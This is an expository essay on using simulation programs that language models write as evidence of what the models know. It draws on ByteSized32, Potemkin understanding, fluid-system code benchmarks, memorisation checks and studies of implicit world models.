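One way to find out what a language model knows about kitchens is to read a kitchen simulation it wrote. The rules are explicit in the code, so they are easier to inspect than knowledge spread across the network's billions of weights. Wang and colleagues gave this as a reason for having language models write the ByteSized32 games, calling code "a more formal and interpretable method to examine a model's world knowledge".

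A simulation's correctness is imperfect evidence of what the language model knows, because the model can know the relevant facts and still write a wrong program, or get a program right by copying it.

### Four causes of a wrong simulation

The kitchen program lets people reach milk through a closed fridge door, which could have several causes. The language model may not know that a closed door blocks access. It may know this but leave it out of the code. It may code it incorrectly, for instance by writing `if "fridge_open" in state`, which tests only whether a variable of that name exists, not whether the fridge is open. Or the description may not have specified the kind of fridge, and the model wrote rules for the open-fronted kind used in shops.

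| Cause | Experiment | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | Ask about closed fridges in plain words, in several ways | The answers are wrong too |
| The model did not use the fact | Ask the same questions, then have the model list the relevant facts before it codes | The answers are right, and the fault disappears once the list is in the prompt |
| It misused the language or library | Have it write the same kitchen in another language, or give it the correct commands | The fault disappears |
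| The description left the matter open | Have several people write the rule from the same description | Their rules differ |

The most obvious experiment, adding the missing rule to the description, cannot separate the first two causes because the program improves in either case. Text2World, for example, reports that language models' scores rose when the description spelled out each action's preconditions. This shows that the models could code the rules, but not whether they already knew them.

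### Recognising a fault and avoiding it

GPT-4 rejected about half of the playthroughs sampled from its own ByteSized32 games, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two experts. Some of the rejected playthroughs had ended in a program error. But GPT-4 also rejected one because the player had taken a banana out of a closed fridge, so the model clearly had the fact that a fridge must be open before anything can be taken out, even though the program it wrote did not include that rule.

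Recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it while writing the program. As the judge, GPT-4 is looking for physical mistakes and needs to find only one, in a few lines where the banana is already coming out of the fridge. As the programmer, it has to think of the fridge door unprompted, along with every other condition in a program of several hundred lines. Its verdicts therefore rule out the first cause for the faults it recognised, but they do not explain why it left the facts out.

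The same gap appears outside simulation. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to use each concept by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing incomplete ones. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still misclassified about 28% of the examples, compared with 50% for random guessing, and failed 40% of the writing and editing tasks. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

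The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They argue that a correct definition is good evidence of understanding in people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku wrongly. If language models make other kinds of mistakes, a correct definition is weaker evidence that they understand. The same argument applies to reading code, since a human programmer who makes players open the fridge will almost certainly make them open the cupboard too, but a reader cannot assume this of a language model.

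Mancoridis and colleagues also had models judge their own examples. In 32% of cases, GPT-4o contradicted itself, either rejecting an example it had written to fit a concept or accepting one it had written not to fit. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 2%, yet it failed to apply concepts about as often as the other models. This limits what self-judgement can reveal about simulations. If a model rejects its own faulty program, it has the relevant fact, but if it accepts the program, it may lack the fact or be making the same mistake twice.

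These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. Some failures may be slips rather than misunderstandings, as when a poet who knows what a haiku is miscounts the syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make.

The clearest evidence that a model can fail to use what it knows when writing a simulation comes from the robot arm in *VisualPatchWorld*. Qwen3-Coder found the equations for the fingertip only after its own general list of mechanisms was added to the prompt.

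### Similar physics in two languages

*Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (Stürmer, Knack and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on two simulators of pipes, pumps and tanks, WNTR and Modelica. WNTR is a Python library for water networks. Modelica is a language in which programmers declare and connect components, and software solves the resulting equations. The models received a neutral format that describes a system as a list of components with their properties, units and connections. For each type of component, they had to write a function that creates the matching object in the simulator.

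Each model tried this three times with up to five kinds of context, ranging from nothing to the library's full source code. The researchers counted how many functions ran, then simulated complete systems and compared the results with those of their own hand-written code. A component counted as correct if

(1/T) Σ |y(t) − ŷ(t)| / (max y − min y) ≤ 0.05

where y is the reference value, ŷ the value in the generated simulation and T the number of time steps. The average error could therefore be at most 5% of the range over which the true value varied.

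The table shows results for two models with access to the full source code. They either wrote the functions in one attempt or worked as coding agents that could revise the functions until they ran.

| Model and method | WNTR: functions that ran | WNTR: components correct | Modelica: functions that ran | Modelica: components correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, one attempt | 83% | 13% | 87% | 0% |
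| Kimi-K2.5, agent | 94% | 38% | 92% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, one attempt | 89% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, agent | 94% | 6% | 85% | 0% |

Qwen3-Coder-Next, a smaller model that specialises in code, did well in Python and badly in Modelica. Stürmer and colleagues write that it outperformed big models on WNTR, but the percentages in their table correspond to 16 successes in 18 attempts, against 15 for Kimi-K2.5. Over all kinds of context, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1 were the strongest on WNTR. In Modelica, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 18 of 39 attempts, against 34 for Kimi-K2.5, and with other kinds of context as few as 7% of its functions ran.

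Stürmer and colleagues attribute the contrast to the amounts of Python and Modelica in the models' training data. This is plausible, but they did not measure those amounts, and the two tests also used different systems. The WNTR networks had up to 92 junctions but simple components, while the Modelica systems were smaller and included controls for the level in a tank. Simulating the same systems in both languages would remove this difference.

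The agents' results are better evidence of programming mistakes, because their only feedback was whether the code ran. This feedback raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's share of working Modelica functions from 46% to 85%, so most of its failures were language errors that it could repair. Even with the feedback, no component in any Modelica simulation behaved correctly.

Stürmer and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental inability of language models to understand physical laws, but their experiment cannot show that, because the simulators already contain the equations of flow. The models had to choose the right component, pass on its properties and convert the units. If a function takes a pipe's diameter in metres and the model gives it in millimetres, the simulation will be wrong however much the model knows about water.

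PhysCodeBench also suggests that programming mistakes are common. When its specialised team of agents switched to a second physics engine, unfamiliar commands explained about two thirds of the drop in score. To train the repairing agent, Xie and colleagues collected 520 faulty programs for the first engine and sorted them by type of error. Of these, 43% misused the engine's commands, 28% had badly chosen physical parameters, 18% had errors at boundaries and 7% had unsuitable time steps. These categories describe what was wrong with the code, and only the first corresponds to a single cause. A ball may have the wrong bounciness because the model lacks the relevant fact, because the model has the fact but did not use it, or because nobody specified what the ball was made of.

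### Details that the description leaves open

In the fluid systems, the input labels a component only as a valve or a pump, but the Modelica library has several classes of each. If the model chooses a different class from the researchers, the choice counts as an error, even though the description didn't specify which class to use.

Test writers can reduce this problem by testing only what the description implies. PhysCodeBench, for example, allows a range of heights for the trampoline bounce, and a second expert checked that each of its physical assertions followed from the instruction.

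Where no such test exists, it can help to have the model write the simulation many times. Suppose a language model writes twenty simulations of a ball falling on a floor, and the ball bounces differently in each. If twenty people given the same description also choose different values for the bounce, the description doesn't determine it. If the people all choose similar values, the model probably doesn't know how such a ball bounces or fails to use what it knows. Agreement among the twenty programs would not show that the model knows, because a model can make the same arbitrary choice every time.

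### Correct programs and recalled ones

The source code of many standard environments is public, so a language model may have been trained on a finished version of the simulator it is asked to write. Dainese and colleagues checked their own results for signs of this. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, some constants in the generated program matched those in the published code. Physics does not determine a simulated cart's mass, so unless the task description gives such values, a match suggests recall. However, the logic of the `step()` function differed from the original. For the simulated robots, the published code relies on the MuJoCo engine, which the generated programs could not use, so the model had no complete program to copy.

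They also tested the code-writing method on 1,000 competition problems from several websites. The best result was on problems from Kattis, where 34.7% were solved even though the benchmark's creators had found no reference solutions for them. No method solved any of the AtCoder problems, although solutions are available online. Published solutions evidently did not guarantee success, but the sites differ in difficulty, and the training data may have included Kattis solutions that the creators did not find.

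Their third piece of evidence is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote a perfect program for the monster game. The researchers had removed the game's randomness and fixed its manuals, so no published program matches their version exactly. The model could still have simplified code it had memorized from the original game.

In PhysCodeBench, Xie and colleagues measured how closely the strongest general models' programs resembled experts' programs for the same test instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. None scored above 0.7. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model can still follow a remembered design while changing the names and order.

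A newly invented world gives stronger protection against the model recalling a program, which is why Lehrach and colleagues made up four of their games. But the description has to supply the invented rules, so a correct program shows that the model can understand rules and code them. It shows little about what the model knows of fridges or falling balls. Simulating a familiar world does require that knowledge, but the model may be recalling a program.

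One way to test whether a model has only memorised a program is to change a single law in a familiar system and see whether the consequences follow. Many published programs for a weight on a spring use the exact solution, a cosine with a fixed frequency. If the force is proportional to x³ instead of x, wide swings take less time than narrow ones, which no cosine of fixed frequency can reproduce. To get the motion right, a model must work it out from the new force instead of repeating the usual program. The worlds in *AutoEnv* where poison restores health allow a similar test, because a program in which poison still does harm reproduces the usual rule instead of the one described.

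### The program and the network that wrote it

Even if a model writes a correct program without copying it, the program may not predict events the way the model itself does. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a CartPole program that predicted every recorded step correctly. Dainese and colleagues also timed the model making predictions directly, without the program, and none of those predictions was right.

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, found a similar contrast in three small worlds with known rules, one of them a simulation of patients waiting for treatment. The generated programs stayed exact in all 24 test runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each step as text completed none. Part of this difference is due to arithmetic, because a person or a language model can write down a rule correctly and still make mistakes when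 applying it to long numbers twenty times.

Researchers can also study a network's own predictions for signs of an *implicit world model*, a consistent picture of the world that nobody wrote down. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new trips, and almost every turn they predicted was legal.

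Legal predictions are weak evidence of what a model knows, as the paper shows with a simple game. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

The researchers therefore used a stricter test. Two routes that reach the same corner, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for treating such pairs alike, and one trained on random routes scored 0.50. A street map reconstructed from the second network's directions contained streets that cannot exist. The first network's faults also made it less reliable after detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal one, its share of valid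 routes fell from 99% to 69%.

GPT-4 had similar trouble with puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it allowed the same further clues after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible.

A code world model passes this kind of test automatically. The function f(s, a) receives only the current state and the action, so the kitchen program cannot treat an open fridge differently depending on how often somebody has opened it. Every program that keeps an explicit state passes, even one that wrongly lets milk pass through the fridge door. The consistency comes from the form of the program, so it is not evidence that the language model's own predictions are consistent.

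In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets. The network predicted positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further on 9,000 simulated two-body systems to predict the size of the gravitational force, and looked for a formula that described its predictions for another 1,000. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions fitted a different, meaningless formula, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), for each of five samples of solar systems. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

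The result depends on how the network learns. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it first had to discover which positions were close together. They used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler had done. With a very short one, it developed an internal representation of the force. For a small time step h, the next position is approximately

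r(t + h) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − h) + h²a

where a is the acceleration due to gravity at the present position. A network that can use only the last two positions has too little information to trace an ellipse and has to work out something equivalent to a. Good predictions are thus compatible with quite different internal models.

These networks were trained only on orbits, so the findings do not carry over directly to large language models. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt called the forces "outcomes" without explaining what they were. All three models could presumably have written Newton's law in one line of Python if asked, so the test shows only that they did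 not recognise the law in the numbers. Asking them for a program that reproduces the numbers would have allowed a direct comparison between what they write and what they predict.

Methods for examining implicit world models are still changing. One common method uses a *probe*, a small extra model trained to predict the state of the world from a network's internal activity. In the Manhattan experiment, probes found the current corner in more than 90% of cases, even for networks whose street maps made no sense. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes can indicate a sound world model where there is none. It tests networks with adversarial sequences, inputs chosen to expose errors.

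### Reading, running and testing the program

A reader can see a program's variables, rules and constants. They can see, for example, that the kitchen has no temperature and that the milk rule ignores the door, but not why the rule ignores it. A comment in the code may also describe something the code does not do, as with the time step of the double pendulum in *ChronoLLM*.

Running the program shows how its rules interact. In the ByteSized32 vending machine game, each rule was sensible, but the player could never afford a snack. Comparing the program with recorded events also shows whether its predictions are right in those situations. General automatic checks establish less. In one of Schwoebel and colleagues' experiments, a small language model's programs all passed such checks, yet none followed the intended rules in every case.

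Each of these methods takes the program's variables as given, but often the language model did not choose them. Schwoebel and colleagues had people specify the variables, actions and rules, and they note that once a program reproduces the rules exactly, any remaining error lies in that specification or in how the system perceives the world. A correct program in such an experiment does not show whether the model would have included a variable such as temperature without being given it.

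When the model does choose the variables, it may leave out temperature because it lacked the relevant knowledge, or because leaving it out is a sensible simplification in a game about fetching milk. Asking the model to extend the program to a night when somebody leaves the milk on the table can help to tell which, because temperature then matters. If the new version adds a temperature and the milk turns sour, the model already had the knowledge when it wrote the original. Testers of the original program also have to look beyond its variables. A tester who works only from the code will check where the milk is and whether the fridge is open, but one who starts from a real kitchen will also check whether the milk is still fresh in the morning.
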